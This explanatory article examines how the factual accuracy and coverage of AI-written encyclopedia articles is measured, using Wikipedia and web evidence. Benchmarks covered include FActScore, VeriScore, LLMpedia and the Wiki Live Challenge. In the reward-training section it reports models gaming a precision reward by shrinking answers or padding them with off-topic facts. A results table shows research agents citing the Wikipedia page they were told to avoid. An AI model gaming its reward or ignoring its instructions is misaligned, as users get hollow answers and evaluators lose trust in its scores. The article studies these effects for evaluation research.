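Checking a standard for internal contradictions is one way to estimate its reliability without an outside authority. Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) did this for the English Wikipedia in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*. They built CLAIRE, a program in which a language model takes a single fact, searches the rest of Wikipedia over several steps for conflicting information, and scores how likely a contradiction is.

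The researchers drew 700 facts at random from a copy of Wikipedia dated 1 November 2024. CLAIRE flagged 44 of them, and human reviewers confirmed that 23 of those contradicted another passage. That is 3.3% of the sample (±1.7 percentage points at 99% confidence). The estimate is a lower bound, because CLAIRE may have missed contradictions among the other 656 facts. Across all of Wikipedia, the same rate would mean between 38 million and 122 million contradicted facts.

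In a typical case, Wikipedia's article on Oscar Niemeyer said that his colleague, the Brazilian architect Lúcio Costa, was 29 in 1936, while Costa's own article said he was born in February 1902, which would have made him 34. When Semnani and colleagues collected 331 such contradictions, more than half were about numbers, and 23% of the whole set were numbers that differed by only one, often in dates. Checkers of AI-written articles prefer claims about dates and ages because they are easy to compare.

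The 3.3% is the share of facts that contradict something else in Wikipedia, not the share that are false. If one article has the wrong birth year for a composer and five others have the right one, all six facts count as inconsistent, though only one is false. But a false statement that appears only once in Wikipedia, or that every relevant page repeats, isn't counted, because nothing contradicts it. The share of false facts could therefore be lower or higher than 3.3%.

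The study's figures by topic need more caution. They range from 5.6% for mathematics to 17.7% for history. Even the lowest is well above the overall rate of 3.3%, so they may be each topic's share of the flagged facts instead of the rate within each topic. The history figure may therefore not mean that a sixth of Wikipedia's facts about history are in dispute.

People had to check the inconsistencies CLAIRE flagged because almost half of the flags were wrong. CLAIRE and the simpler programs tested often failed to distinguish people or things with the same name, and sometimes treated ordinary rounding as a contradiction. But eight experienced Wikipedia editors found 64.7% more inconsistencies per hour with CLAIRE than with search engines and any other tools they chose, including chatbots.

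### How contradictions get into test sets

Researchers often build fact-checking datasets by taking a claim, finding a Wikipedia passage that supports or refutes it, and recording the verdict. This method works only if no other page contradicts that passage. Semnani and colleagues tested that assumption on FEVEROUS, a large dataset of this kind, and found that 7.3% of the claims labeled as supported conflicted with something else in Wikipedia. The figure was 4.0% for AmbigQA, a set of questions meant to have only one answer each.

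According to one claim in FEVEROUS, François de Bourbon-Montpensier became Duke of Châtellerault in 1515. A table elsewhere in Wikipedia dates the title to 1492, the year he was born. A fact-checking program that finds the table will mark the claim false and lose a point, even though it has found real evidence. In the opposite case, where the labeller relied on the faulty page, a program loses a point for a correct answer. Developers who use such data to train or choose a program partly reward it for opening the same page as the labeller.

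Errors in the standard can make an AI-written article look less accurate than it is. Wikipedia refuted 1.2% of GPT-5-mini's claims, but other Wikipedia pages contradict a larger share of Wikipedia's own facts, so some of the refuted claims may be correct and Wikipedia wrong. A standard with a few percent of bad entries is adequate for showing that a model gets 30% of its claims wrong, but it is poorly suited to deciding whether a model with a 1% error rate is better than one with 2%, unless someone checks the refuted claims against the original sources.

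### Subjects the standard doesn't cover

A standard can also have nothing on a subject. Saeed and Razniewski let their models choose what to write about by following links from one article to the next, and Wikipedia had an article on only 56.7% of the subjects that came up. The other 43% can't be checked against it. Even when a claim can be checked, the evidence often neither confirms nor refutes it. Saeed and Razniewski warn readers of their site that this result doesn't mean the claim is false, and that "supported" doesn't mean permanently true, since the world and the sources both change.

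Subjects without a Wikipedia article tend to be obscure, and models invent more about obscure subjects, so the standard leaves out the subjects where errors are likely to be most common. A study that tests only subjects with an article will probably find a lower hallucination rate than a reader would encounter across a whole AI-written encyclopedia.

Some claims can't be settled by consulting more reference works. Greenstein and Zhu, in *Do Experts or Crowd-based Models Produce More Bias?*, compared Britannica and Wikipedia articles on the same US political topics. They describe this as contested knowledge, which involves "subjective, unverifiable, or controversial information". Instead of counting errors, they measured how far each article leaned towards Democratic or Republican views. A checker who uses either encyclopedia as the standard for such a topic adopts any slant it has.

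### Gaps by region and gender

Wikipedia covers Western subjects better than those from the Global South, and the imbalance in its coverage of men and women is well documented. The makeup of its contributors is one likely reason. El Louadi cites a 2018 survey in which 90% of contributors were men, and an earlier report in which nearly three quarters were in five English-speaking countries.

These gaps can distort a measurement even if every sentence in Wikipedia is true. Suppose a model writes equally accurate biographies of two chemists, one from Zurich and one from Accra. If Wikipedia has a long article on the first and three sentences on the second, many more claims about the second will be unverifiable. Anyone who counts those claims as hallucinations will conclude that the model is less accurate about Ghanaian chemists, when the difference is in Wikipedia's coverage.

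Measures of coverage have the opposite problem. When Wikipedia is the reference, they don't penalize a model for omitting facts that Wikipedia also omits, and they don't credit it for including them. This matters in practice, since Saeed and Razniewski report that an earlier knowledge base extracted from a language model represented women better than Wikipedia does.

### When the model has read the standard

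Developers train language models on Wikipedia, so testing a model against Wikipedia partly tests whether it has memorized the text. This is fine if the researcher wants to measure recall, but it is a problem if the score is supposed to predict how the model will do on subjects outside its training data. Such a test also can't catch mistakes that the model learned from Wikipedia.

A deep research agent can draw on the reference article more directly, by finding it during its search and paraphrasing it. Blocking that page and its many copies on other sites removes most of this problem, but doesn't remove what the model learned in training.

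Wang and colleagues tried to limit the overlap by using only Good Articles that editors had created between March and December 2025, after the training data of the models they tested had mostly ended. This protection is temporary because developers can train newer models on the same articles. Editors have also had less time to correct recent articles. The oldest in this set had existed for less than ten months when the researchers saved their copies, while articles that editors have been correcting for twenty years are the most likely to be in the models' training data.

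## Checking an article claim by claim

A single verdict on a whole article isn't very informative, because most articles are right about some things and wrong about others. Even single sentences often mix the two. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) found that sentences in biographies written by ChatGPT contained an average of 4.4 pieces of information, and 40% of the sentences included both supported and unsupported information.

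Researchers split an article into claims, retrieve evidence about them, and judge each claim against that evidence. Min and colleagues introduced FActScore, which made this procedure standard. Later researchers changed where the evidence comes from and which claims count.

### Biographies checked against Wikipedia

Min and colleagues asked three systems for biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages, from different parts of the world and with different levels of fame. A language model first split each biography into "atomic facts", short sentences with one piece of information each, and human annotators corrected the result. Other annotators, with experience in fact-checking, then checked every fact against the English Wikipedia.

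One sentence said that Ylona Garcia had appeared in three television shows, and splitting it produced eight facts. Wikipedia supported four of them, including her appearance in one of the shows, but not her appearances in the other two. The remaining two facts were that those two programmes are TV shows. The annotators labelled these facts "irrelevant" because they matter only if she appeared in the programmes.

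A system's FActScore is the average share of supported facts in the biographies it agreed to write. OpenAI's InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and Perplexity, which searches the web, 71.5%. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the most famous people to 16% for the most obscure. All three also made more errors towards the end of a biography than at the beginning.

The scores depend heavily on how irrelevant facts are counted. Min and colleagues kept them in the total, where they count against the system. Perplexity had many because it often copied search results that had little to do with the person. Leaving them out raises its score from 71.5% to about 85%.

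FActScore also puts contradicted facts and unmentioned facts into one category, "not supported". Min and colleagues examined 30 of Perplexity's unsupported facts. For 13 of them, they found a sentence in Wikipedia that contradicted the fact. For seven others, they inferred the error because Wikipedia didn't mention the fact. For example, Perplexity had written that Julia Faye appeared in the 1934 film *Cleopatra*, but her Wikipedia page and the film's page don't mention each other. The inference is reasonable because pages about films usually list the cast, but a missing mention is weaker evidence than a contradiction.

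Checking one biography by hand cost about $4, so Min and colleagues also automated the work. For each fact, their program retrieves five passages from the person's Wikipedia page and uses a language model to classify the fact as true or false. For each of the three systems, the best version of the program came within two percentage points of the human score. They then used it on 6,500 biographies, which would have cost $26,000 to check by hand.

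The method assumes that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts are equally important, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because they roughly fit these assumptions, although Wikipedia contains some contradictions. Equal importance is harder to accept for an encyclopedia. If an article states four facts about a politician, and gets her party wrong but three trivial details about her committees right, it scores 75%.

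### Searching the web for each claim

In 2024, Wei and colleagues published SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), which uses Google Search instead of Wikipedia and so can check text on almost any subject. *HalluLens*, a 2025 benchmark, reports that SAFE used GPT-3.5 as the judge. Searching the web makes claims harder to prepare. FActScore can check "he was born in 1936" because it is already set to use that person's page, but a search engine needs the name, so SAFE has a language model rewrite vague references. The model then discards claims that aren't relevant to the original question.

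Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, tested SAFE on five texts and found that it discarded 11% of 211 claims, and that 58% of the discarded claims were relevant. One text answered a question about what furnished castles looked like inside, and SAFE discarded the construction dates of a Sicilian castle that the answer discussed.

They also found that SAFE split text too finely. From a sentence about Longwood House, it extracted four claims: that the house is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best Napoleonic museums, and one of the best in the world. The first is trivial and raises the score. The last two are opinions that no source can settle, and they overlap, so the article can lose two points for one remark.

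Song and colleagues proposed VeriScore, a method that extracts only verifiable claims. They define such a claim as a single event or state with all the details needed to identify it, and they exclude advice, opinions and fiction. The model receives each sentence with the sentences around it, so it can replace "he" with a name immediately. Three human raters compared the results with SAFE's on 120 texts and preferred VeriScore's in 93% of their judgments.

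The size of a claim affects the score. VeriScore treats "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California" as one claim with three parts. If the year were wrong, the whole claim would fail. FActScore would probably split it into three facts and count two as supported. The same article can therefore score lower under VeriScore than under FActScore.

VeriScore uses each claim as a search query and collects the titles and short excerpts of up to ten results. A claim is supported if the results support all its parts, and contradicted if any result contradicts a part that no other result supports. Otherwise it is inconclusive. Human annotators who applied these rules to 320 claims found 55% supported, 2.8% contradicted and 42.2% inconclusive. Because so few claims were contradicted, Song and colleagues counted contradicted and inconclusive claims together as unsupported when they calculated scores.

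The method is still in use. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), a paper on reducing errors in long answers, uses VeriScore as its main measure, with GPT-5 as the underlying model. Other researchers have tried to make the method faster or give it better evidence. *VeriFastScore* (2025) trains a small model to extract and check all the claims at about the same time. According to *ElementCheck* (2026), FaStFact uses longer sections of web pages because search excerpts often contain too little to settle a claim.

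Splitting the text is probably the most reliable of the three steps. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports that two of its authors checked 410 claims a model had extracted from 15 answers. Only one claim misstated the original text, and the model had missed only three. Another 13 were accurate but made no sense out of context, which is a problem if the next step is a web search.

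### Four rates from three verdicts

Saeed and Razniewski counted supported, refuted and unverifiable claims separately when they checked the articles in *LLMpedia*. Suppose a checker extracts N claims from an article, and the standard supports S of them, refutes R and leaves U unverifiable. The last column of the table shows the results of their four formulas for an article with seven supported claims, one refuted and two unverifiable.

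| Rate | Formula | Ten-claim article |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | S / (S + R) | 7/8 = 87.5% |
| True rate | S / N | 7/10 = 70% |
| False rate | R / N | 1/10 = 10% |
| Unverifiable rate | U / N | 2/10 = 20% |

Precision leaves out unverifiable claims, while the true rate treats them as failures. The names can mislead readers comparing studies, because Min and colleagues and Song and colleagues use "precision" for the share of all claims that are supported. This article would have a precision of 70% by their definition and 87.5% by Saeed and Razniewski's.

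The share of claims that are actually true can differ from both numbers. If the standard and the judge made no mistakes, it is between 70% (if both unverifiable claims are false) and 90% (if both are true). The width of this range equals the unverifiable rate, so a checker who finds more evidence can narrow it even if the article stays the same.

Precision can also hide how little the evidence settled. An article with one supported claim and nine unverifiable ones has a precision of 100%.

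### An encyclopedia written from memory

To build LLMpedia, Saeed and Razniewski had three models each start with an article on the American engineer Vannevar Bush and follow the links they generated. GPT-5-mini wrote about a million articles this way, while Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and a version of DeepSeek's V3 wrote about 120,000 each. The rest of LLMpedia's 1.3 million articles came mainly from smaller sets on chosen topics. Despite the shared starting point, only 7.3% of the subjects in the first 120,000 articles from each model appeared in all three collections.

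Checking every article would have been expensive, so Saeed and Razniewski took samples. A small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1-nano, extracted up to ten claims from each sampled article. A program fetched the subject's full Wikipedia article as evidence. In a separate check, it searched the web, prioritizing the 133 vetted domains, and used up to three pages about the subject. GPT-4.1-nano then judged the claims, and a human annotator agreed with most of its verdicts in a small sample.

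The judge was instructed to call a claim "refuted" only if the evidence stated something incompatible with it, such as a different founding year. When the judge called a claim refuted but explained that the evidence "does not mention" it, the program changed the verdict to "unverifiable". This changed 2.3% of the initial "refuted" verdicts.

Ten claims are a small part of an article. GPT-5-mini's articles averaged 885 words in the comparison of the three models, and ChatGPT's biographies in the FActScore study had about 35 facts in 155 words. At that density, an 885-word article would contain about 200 facts, so ten claims would be around 5% of them. The instructions also didn't ask for a random selection. A model picking ten claims probably favours prominent ones near the beginning, where Min and colleagues found fewer errors, so the whole article may be less accurate than the sample suggests.

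Wikipedia covered 567 of the subjects in a random sample of 1,000 articles. GPT-5-mini's rates of 68.4% supported, 1.2% refuted and 30.5% unverifiable come from those 567. The program found at least one usable web page for 311 of the other 433 subjects. The web evidence supported 57.6% of the claims about those 311 subjects, refuted 0.6% and left 41.8% unsettled.

Neither set of rates includes the other 122 subjects, because there was nothing to check them against. If all their claims count as unverifiable, the figures for the whole sample are about 57% supported, 1% refuted and 42% unverifiable. Some of these subjects may not exist. Saeed and Razniewski warn that a model following its own links can write an article about something it has made up.

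Saeed and Razniewski emphasise that the true rate of 68.4% is more than 21 percentage points below the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects. The two figures are not directly comparable, because unverifiable claims make up nearly all of the shortfall in the articles, while every MMLU question has a known answer.

### Further from the starting point

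GPT-5-mini's true rate fell as its subjects got further from the starting article, Vannevar Bush. The table shows the results by number of links from that article, for subjects with a Wikipedia page.

| Links from start | Articles checked | Share of subjects on Wikipedia | True rate | False rate | Unverifiable rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100% | 94.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| 2 | 184 | 92% | 84.6% | 1.1% | 14.4% |
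| 3 | 168 | 84% | 80.3% | 0.6% | 19.1% |
| 4 | 134 | 67% | 72.6% | 1.4% | 26.0% |
| 5 | 111 | 55.5% | 69.0% | 1.2% | 29.8% |
| 6 | 102 | 51% | 56.0% | 1.0% | 43.0% |

The 94% at the top is based on only ten articles, so the fall from 84.6% to 56% is better evidence. The number of links is only a rough measure of obscurity, since a famous singer can be six links away from an American engineer. But the share of subjects with a Wikipedia article falls at every step after the first, so later subjects seem to be more obscure on average.

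The false rate hardly changes, and almost all of the decline in the true rate comes from an increase in unverifiable claims. Saeed and Razniewski conclude that the gap between exam scores and articles is "a coverage problem, not a hallucination problem". In their view, the model contains information about obscure subjects that is missing from the available sources.

### The same subjects on Grokipedia

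Saeed and Razniewski also compared LLMpedia with Grokipedia. They collected 1,000 of the most heavily edited Wikipedia articles whose subjects Grokipedia also covered, and had GPT-5-mini write about the same subjects from memory. They downloaded Grokipedia's versions on 24 February 2026 and took up to ten claims from each GPT-5-mini and Grokipedia article.

| | LLMpedia, against Wikipedia | Grokipedia, against Wikipedia | LLMpedia, against the web | Grokipedia, against the web |
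|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 98.6% | 97.3% | 98.8% | 97.0% |
| True rate | 86.0% | 79.1% | 76.3% | 73.4% |
| False rate | 0.8% | 1.8% | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Unverifiable rate | 13.3% | 19.1% | 23.0% | 24.9% |

LLMpedia did better than Grokipedia on every rate, although GPT-5-mini had no sources to consult. Grokipedia's wording was closer to Wikipedia's, scoring 0.49 to LLMpedia's 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives more weight to shared rare words. Saeed and Razniewski call this the "retrieval trap", meaning that an article can stay close to Wikipedia's text without being as accurate.

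When claims are checked against Wikipedia, LLMpedia's true rate is 6.9 points higher than Grokipedia's, but most of that lead comes from Grokipedia's extra unverifiable claims. Grokipedia's articles averaged 7,376 words, compared with 2,016 for LLMpedia, so they probably contain many details that Wikipedia leaves out. A correct detail that appears in a newspaper but not in Wikipedia would lower Grokipedia's true rate. When claims are checked against web evidence, the lead shrinks to 2.9 points, and the large variation between articles implies a margin of error of almost three points.

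The false rates are better evidence against Grokipedia, because a claim counts as false only when the evidence contradicts it. Grokipedia's false rate is more than twice LLMpedia's with either kind of evidence, and the difference is much too large to be chance. Grokipedia's articles are also more than three times as long, so if claims are equally dense in both, a typical Grokipedia article contains about eight times as many refuted claims.

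These subjects are about the easiest for a model working from memory, because heavily edited Wikipedia articles tend to be about famous people and events. The result doesn't suggest that GPT-5-mini would beat an encyclopedia with sources on a minor chemist.

Neither comparison would reveal a slanted article. In the topic sets, Saeed and Razniewski told the models to write from a left-leaning, conservative or neutral point of view. On Dutch colonisation, the left-leaning articles used words such as "exploitation" and "plunder" 5.6 more times per 1,000 words than the conservative ones. Yet for any given model and topic, precision differed by at most 3.6 points between viewpoints.

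### Obscure knowledge or plausible invention

The low false rate shows that GPT-5-mini rarely contradicts Wikipedia on matters that Wikipedia discusses. It is much weaker evidence about claims that Wikipedia doesn't discuss, because invented details are hard to refute. If a model gives Ilse Varnholt, the made-up observatory director, the wrong birth year, her Wikipedia article will probably contain the right one. If the model invents a year of study in Leipzig, no article is likely to mention that she never studied there, so the claim will be unverifiable and won't raise the false rate.

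Obscure people have shorter Wikipedia articles, which confirm fewer facts and contradict fewer inventions. If models invent more about obscure people, the results could therefore show the same pattern as a shortage of sources. Missing articles can't be the direct cause of the decline in the table, because every subject in the table has a Wikipedia article. The theory of why models hallucinate also predicts that they invent more about obscure subjects.

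Comparing models on the same subjects helps to show whether unverifiable claims are mostly made up or mostly obscure knowledge. On 1,000 subjects that all three models had written about, the true rate was 88.6% for GPT-5-mini, 85.8% for DeepSeek and 79.1% for Llama. The checker used the same Wikipedia articles for all three, and Llama's articles were slightly shorter than GPT-5-mini's on average. It seems more likely that Llama makes up more claims than that it includes more obscure facts, because it also got more of the well-documented facts wrong (its precision was 95.2%, compared with 98.5% for GPT-5-mini).

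The unverifiable rate also depends on how a model is told to write. In a preliminary test on 500 articles per set-up, Saeed and Razniewski had GPT-5-mini first list facts about the subject and keep only those it was at least 75% confident in. This lowered the unverifiable rate from 6.0% to 3.4% and the false rate from 4.5% to 3.6%. Wikipedia's coverage hadn't changed, so at least some of the unverifiable claims seem to have come from the model guessing. However, each set-up produced its own articles, so different subjects may explain part of the change. Longer reasoning had the opposite effect, and without the list of facts the false rate rose to 8.2%.

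The false rate of 4.5% is surprising because the same writing set-up later gave 1.2%. In the preliminary test, Wikipedia left only 6% of claims unsettled, compared with 30.5% in the main sample. One explanation is that fuller evidence exposes more errors. The judge may also have been more likely to mark a claim false when the evidence didn't address it, so it is risky to treat 1.2% as a fixed false rate for GPT-5-mini.

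The most direct evidence would come from people tracking down unverifiable claims by hand, but the available checks are small and give very different answers:

- Min and colleagues searched the whole web for 30 of ChatGPT's unsupported facts about little-known people, and could confirm only three. One was the title of a memoir that Wikipedia didn't mention. Some of the other 27 may have been facts that Wikipedia contradicted, so the share of true facts among the unmentioned ones could be higher than 10%.
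- Song and colleagues followed up 15 inconclusive claims. Two were too vague to check, one turned out to be correct, and one was weakly contradicted. They could not settle the other 11, even with further searching.
- Saeed and Razniewski show an article on the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics in which Wikipedia left six of ten claims unsettled. Web evidence supported five of those six.

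The computational linguistics meeting is well documented online and was chosen for a demonstration, so it is probably not typical. ChatGPT in 2023 was a much weaker model than GPT-5-mini, so the memoir check may be too pessimistic. The next table applies different assumptions to GPT-5-mini's results on subjects that Wikipedia covers, to show how much the answer matters.

| Share of unverifiable claims that are true | Share of all claims that are false |
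|---|---|
| All | 1% |
| Five in six, as in the article on the meeting | 6% |
| Half | 16% |
| One in ten, as in the check of ChatGPT | 29% |
| None | 32% |

A related audit gives some reason to doubt the top row. *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues, including Razniewski, 2025) examined 100 million short factual statements that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had produced from memory. It put their overall accuracy at 75% and listed hallucination among the major problems. The model and format were different, so the figure doesn't transfer directly to LLMpedia, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that nearly all of a model's obscure claims are knowledge.

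Saeed and Razniewski are more cautious in their later demonstration paper, where they describe the unverifiable claims as "long-tail knowledge or plausible hallucination, the evidence cannot tell". This describes their results better than "a coverage problem". The evidence is consistent with a mixture of the two, and the comparison between models suggests that a substantial share of the unverifiable claims is invented.

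### Evidence found by name

Some claims are unverifiable only because the checker looked in the wrong place. Saeed and Razniewski search for evidence using only the subject's name, so that the article can't influence what evidence they find. Searching for a whole claim, such as "Ilse Varnholt studied in Leipzig", favours pages that contain those words, which might include copies of the AI-written article.

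Checking a biography only against the person's own Wikipedia page can miss many facts recorded on other pages. One of Perplexity's biographies described Zamfir Arbore as a staff member of *Românul*, a Romanian newspaper. Wikipedia's page on the newspaper confirms this, but his own page doesn't mention it, so Min and colleagues' annotator marked the fact as unsupported. They re-examined 30 of Perplexity's facts that had been marked unsupported and found that three had the wrong label, typically for this reason.

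But searching for each claim separately doesn't solve the problem. VeriScore does this, and 42% of its claims were still inconclusive. Short search excerpts were part of the reason, but when Song and colleagues read the full pages for 15 of those claims, they could settle only one more. Their texts included long explanations of history and science, which are harder to look up than a date or a job, so the inconclusive share might be lower for encyclopedia articles.

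*FactAlign* (2024) replaced SAFE's Google search with a search of Wikipedia and got similar results, with a correlation of 0.93 for the number of supported claims and 0.82 for unsupported ones. The choice of source may therefore matter less than expected, although these correlations show only that the same answers tended to score well with both. One source could still leave many more claims unsettled than the other.

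A judge can also fail to use evidence it already has. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, ran 293 claims from existing fact-checking datasets through a system built on a small open model. They first gave it small collections of text in which the right passages were easy to find. The system still answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that the evidence should have settled, and for 33 of them the judge had all the evidence it needed. Of these 33, the judge left 15 undecided and decided the other 18, but automatic rules for catching careless verdicts overruled those 18 decisions.

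One of those claims was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The judge found the passage that contradicts this and reasoned correctly that the claim was false, but then gave the verdict "supported". Because no passage supported the claim, the rules changed the verdict to "not enough information".

Accuracy still depends heavily on finding the evidence. The system's accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points when Pavlíček and colleagues made it search about 20 million Wikipedia passages or, for the other claims, large collections of archived web pages. More elaborate search strategies didn't recover the loss.

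GPT-4.1-nano is a different judge with simpler rules, so we can't tell from these numbers how many of LLMpedia's unverifiable claims have the same cause. Finding out would require people to check a few hundred of those claims, chosen at random, by searching for each one, starting with the evidence the judge already had. Saeed and Razniewski have published their articles, claims and verdicts, so anyone could do this.

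## Measuring how much of an expert article is covered

Checking an article claim by claim doesn't show what the model left out. To measure that, some researchers set a target number of facts for an article, and others compare AI-written articles with Wikipedia's articles on the same subjects.

### Why precision rewards short articles

A biography with one correct fact and no errors has a factual precision of 100%, the same as one with 50 correct facts and no errors, which is much harder to write. Models can learn to exploit this. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, used reinforcement learning, which scores a model's answers and gradually adjusts the model to score higher. When the score measured only precision, the model learned to write much shorter and less detailed answers. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement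 Learning*, likewise found that training on FActScore consistently reduced recall.

Rewarding the number of correct facts as well doesn't fully solve the problem. When Chen and colleagues asked one of their early models who Leon Wildes was, the response described him as an immigration attorney, claimed that details of his work weren't readily available, and then gave a long series of correct facts about immigration law. The response was precise and detailed but contained almost nothing about Wildes.

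The final reward had three parts: precision, the logarithm of the number of correct facts (so that each extra fact adds less), and a judge model's verdict on whether the answer was better than the original model's. Across six tests, training with this reward lowered the hallucination rate by an average of 23.1 percentage points while the answers contained 23% more correct facts, so a model doesn't always have to write less to be more accurate.

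### A target number of facts

Wei and colleagues, who created SAFE, also proposed a score that penalises short answers. According to *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025), they considered it impossible in most cases to list every claim that an ideal long answer should contain. They replaced the list with a number, K, which is how many supported claims an answer needs for full recall. If an article makes N claims and the evidence supports S of them, the score, called F1@K, is:

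> precision P = S / N
>
> recall R = S / K, up to a maximum of 1
>
> F1@K = 2PR / (P + R)

The last line is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, an average that stays closer to the lower of the two. If the evidence supports 40 of an article's 50 claims and K is 64, precision is 0.80, recall is 0.625 and F1@K is about 0.70. The table compares this article with two others.

| Article | Supported claims | Precision | Recall | F1@64 |
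|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and safe | 3 of 3 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| The example above | 40 of 50 | 0.80 | 0.625 | 0.70 |
| Long and careless | 64 of 100 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.78 |

The careless article now scores highest instead of the short one, although it has 36 unsupported claims and the middle one has only ten. An encyclopedia editor would probably prefer the middle one. *FactReasoner* (2025) gives a smaller example of the same effect, in which an answer with a precision of only 0.43 gets an F1@K of 0.57 when K is 7.

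The score also depends heavily on K. The article with 40 supported claims out of 50 would score 0.89 if K were 32, and 0.45 if K were 128. Song and colleagues set K to the median number of claims in all tested models' answers for a given type of task, and *Only Say What You Know* uses the median number of supported claims. In both cases, adding a few models that write long answers can lower an unchanged article's score. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, call such targets brittle, because the right number of facts also depends on the question and on how much detail the reader wants.

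F1@K does not measure which facts an article contains, so the answer about Leon Wildes could score well. An evaluator needs a list of specific facts to detect that an article omits his most important cases, and an existing human-written article about him is an obvious source for that list.

### STORM and FreshWiki

Shao, Jiang and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt at this kind of comparison in *Assisting in Writing Wikipedia-like Articles From Scratch with Large Language Models*. They built STORM, a system that researches a subject before writing about it. STORM uses the tables of contents of Wikipedia articles on related subjects to come up with several points of view. For each one, a language model playing a writer asks questions, and a simulated expert answers them from web searches. STORM turns the results into an outline, then writes the article section by section.

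STORM's developers tested it on FreshWiki, a set of articles they collected from Wikipedia's 100 most-edited pages in each month from February 2022 to September 2023. They chose recent pages so that the articles wouldn't be in the models' training data, and used an automatic quality rater to remove weak ones. STORM then generated articles on 100 of the subjects, with the original Wikipedia article excluded from its search results.

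One measure used to evaluate STORM was entity recall, the share of names in the human-written article (such as people, places and organisations) that also appear in the generated one. STORM's articles contained 14.1% of the names, compared with 12.6% for a simpler system with search and 5.1% for a model writing from memory. Despite STORM's low recall, a judge model gave its coverage an average of 4.88 out of 5.

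Ten experienced Wikipedia editors were less generous, giving STORM an average of 4.0 out of 7 for coverage on 20 of the subjects. They said its articles were less informative than real Wikipedia pages, although one editor found more depth in the AI-written ones. All ten agreed that STORM could help them with research before writing.

Matching names measures coverage only roughly. An article gets credit for mentioning an architect even if every claim about him is wrong, and it loses credit for omitting a minor official. Comparing facts instead avoids the first problem, but an article still loses credit for leaving out unimportant facts.

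### The Wiki Live Challenge

In February 2026, Wang and colleagues published the Wiki Live Challenge, which compares articles fact by fact. They found 304 Wikipedia pages created between March and December 2025 that had already become Good Articles by passing a volunteer's review. They ranked these by the number of links to sources and the complexity of their structure, left out simple lists, and kept 100. These cover 15 categories, including mathematics, warfare and video games.

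In mid-December 2025, they had 11 deep research systems write about the same subjects, with instructions not to search or read Wikipedia. They then measured coverage in four steps:

1. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, extracts a list of facts from the Good Article. The average number ranges from 70 for articles on food and agriculture to 224 for those on warfare.
2. For each fact, a search program picks out the ten most relevant statements in the AI-written article.
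3. Gemini 2.5 Flash decides whether those statements confirm the fact, contradict it or do neither.
4. The fact scores 1 if the statements confirm it, and 0 otherwise.

An article's coverage is its average score:

> fact coverage = Wikipedia facts that the AI-written article confirms / all Wikipedia facts on the list

An article that confirms 45 of 150 facts has a coverage of 30%. The method probably misses some facts that an article contains. The search program may not find the right statement. The judge's instructions also require a single statement to confirm the fact, so a fact spread over two sentences may count as missing. Jafari and colleagues instead let their judge combine several sentences.

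Wang and colleagues also calculated what they call reference accuracy. They downloaded the web page cited for each statement and had the model compare the two:

> reference accuracy = statements that their cited page supports / all statements extracted with a citation

The table shows their results in percent, with the systems in order of coverage. LangChain is an open-source framework for building research agents, tested here with two OpenAI models. A dash means Wang and colleagues give no figure, usually because the system didn't format its citations in a usable way.

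| System | Fact coverage | Reference accuracy | Contradicts Wikipedia | Contradicts its own source | Cites the forbidden page |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 30.76 | 41.68 | 7.79 | 4.58 | 14.74 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 29.21 | 28.27 | 7.74 | 3.04 | 33.77 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Deep Research | 28.83 | 66.98 | 7.62 | 4.23 | 23.35 |
| OpenAI o3 Deep Research | 25.12 | 57.44 | 9.12 | 3.95 | 0.83 |
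| Doubao Deep Research | 22.97 | 37.05 | 9.78 | 4.65 | 0.00 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 22.73 | – | 9.89 | – | – |
| Qwen-3-max Deep Research | 22.22 | 61.44 | 10.41 | 6.87 | 4.67 |
| LangChain with GPT-5 | 20.96 | 67.60 | 10.45 | 3.14 | 0.09 |
| Grok Deep Search | 20.73 | 60.63 | 11.40 | 4.96 | 0.00 |
| LangChain with GPT-4.1 | 7.08 | 7.34 | 24.69 | 2.94 | 1.13 |
| Deep Researcher | 5.62 | – | 9.98 | – | – |

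Even the best system stated less than a third of the facts in the Good Articles. Deep Researcher came last because it often stopped after very little searching and left its reports incomplete.

Reference accuracy ranged from 7.34% to 67.60%. LangChain with GPT-4.1 scored lowest, mainly because it cited so little. Perplexity may have scored low because it cites only some of the pages it retrieves and because a checker can't read pages behind a paywall. Wang and colleagues therefore treat this score as supplementary. A high score doesn't imply good coverage, since LangChain with GPT-5 had the highest reference accuracy but stated only about a fifth of the Wikipedia facts.

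A separate test of writing quality in the same study makes the AI-written articles look more complete. A judge model, which agreed with human annotators about 84% of the time, compared each AI-written article with the Good Article on 39 criteria, eight of them about breadth. Gemini 3 Pro's articles won 67% of the comparisons on breadth, although they contained only 29% of the Good Articles' facts. The two results are compatible because the breadth criteria include covering the main aspects of a subject and leaving out unnecessary detail. An article can have a section on every main aspect and still give only a few facts in each.

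### The missing facts about parasitic ants

Wang and colleagues plotted which facts from the Good Article "Parasitic ant" each system had stated. All the systems covered the general definitions and did well on the sections that describe how things happen, such as the one on methods. They did badly on the more specialised sections about phylogeny (the evolutionary relationships between species) and defence. None gave the precise figures, such as numbers of genes, and they missed much of the technical vocabulary.

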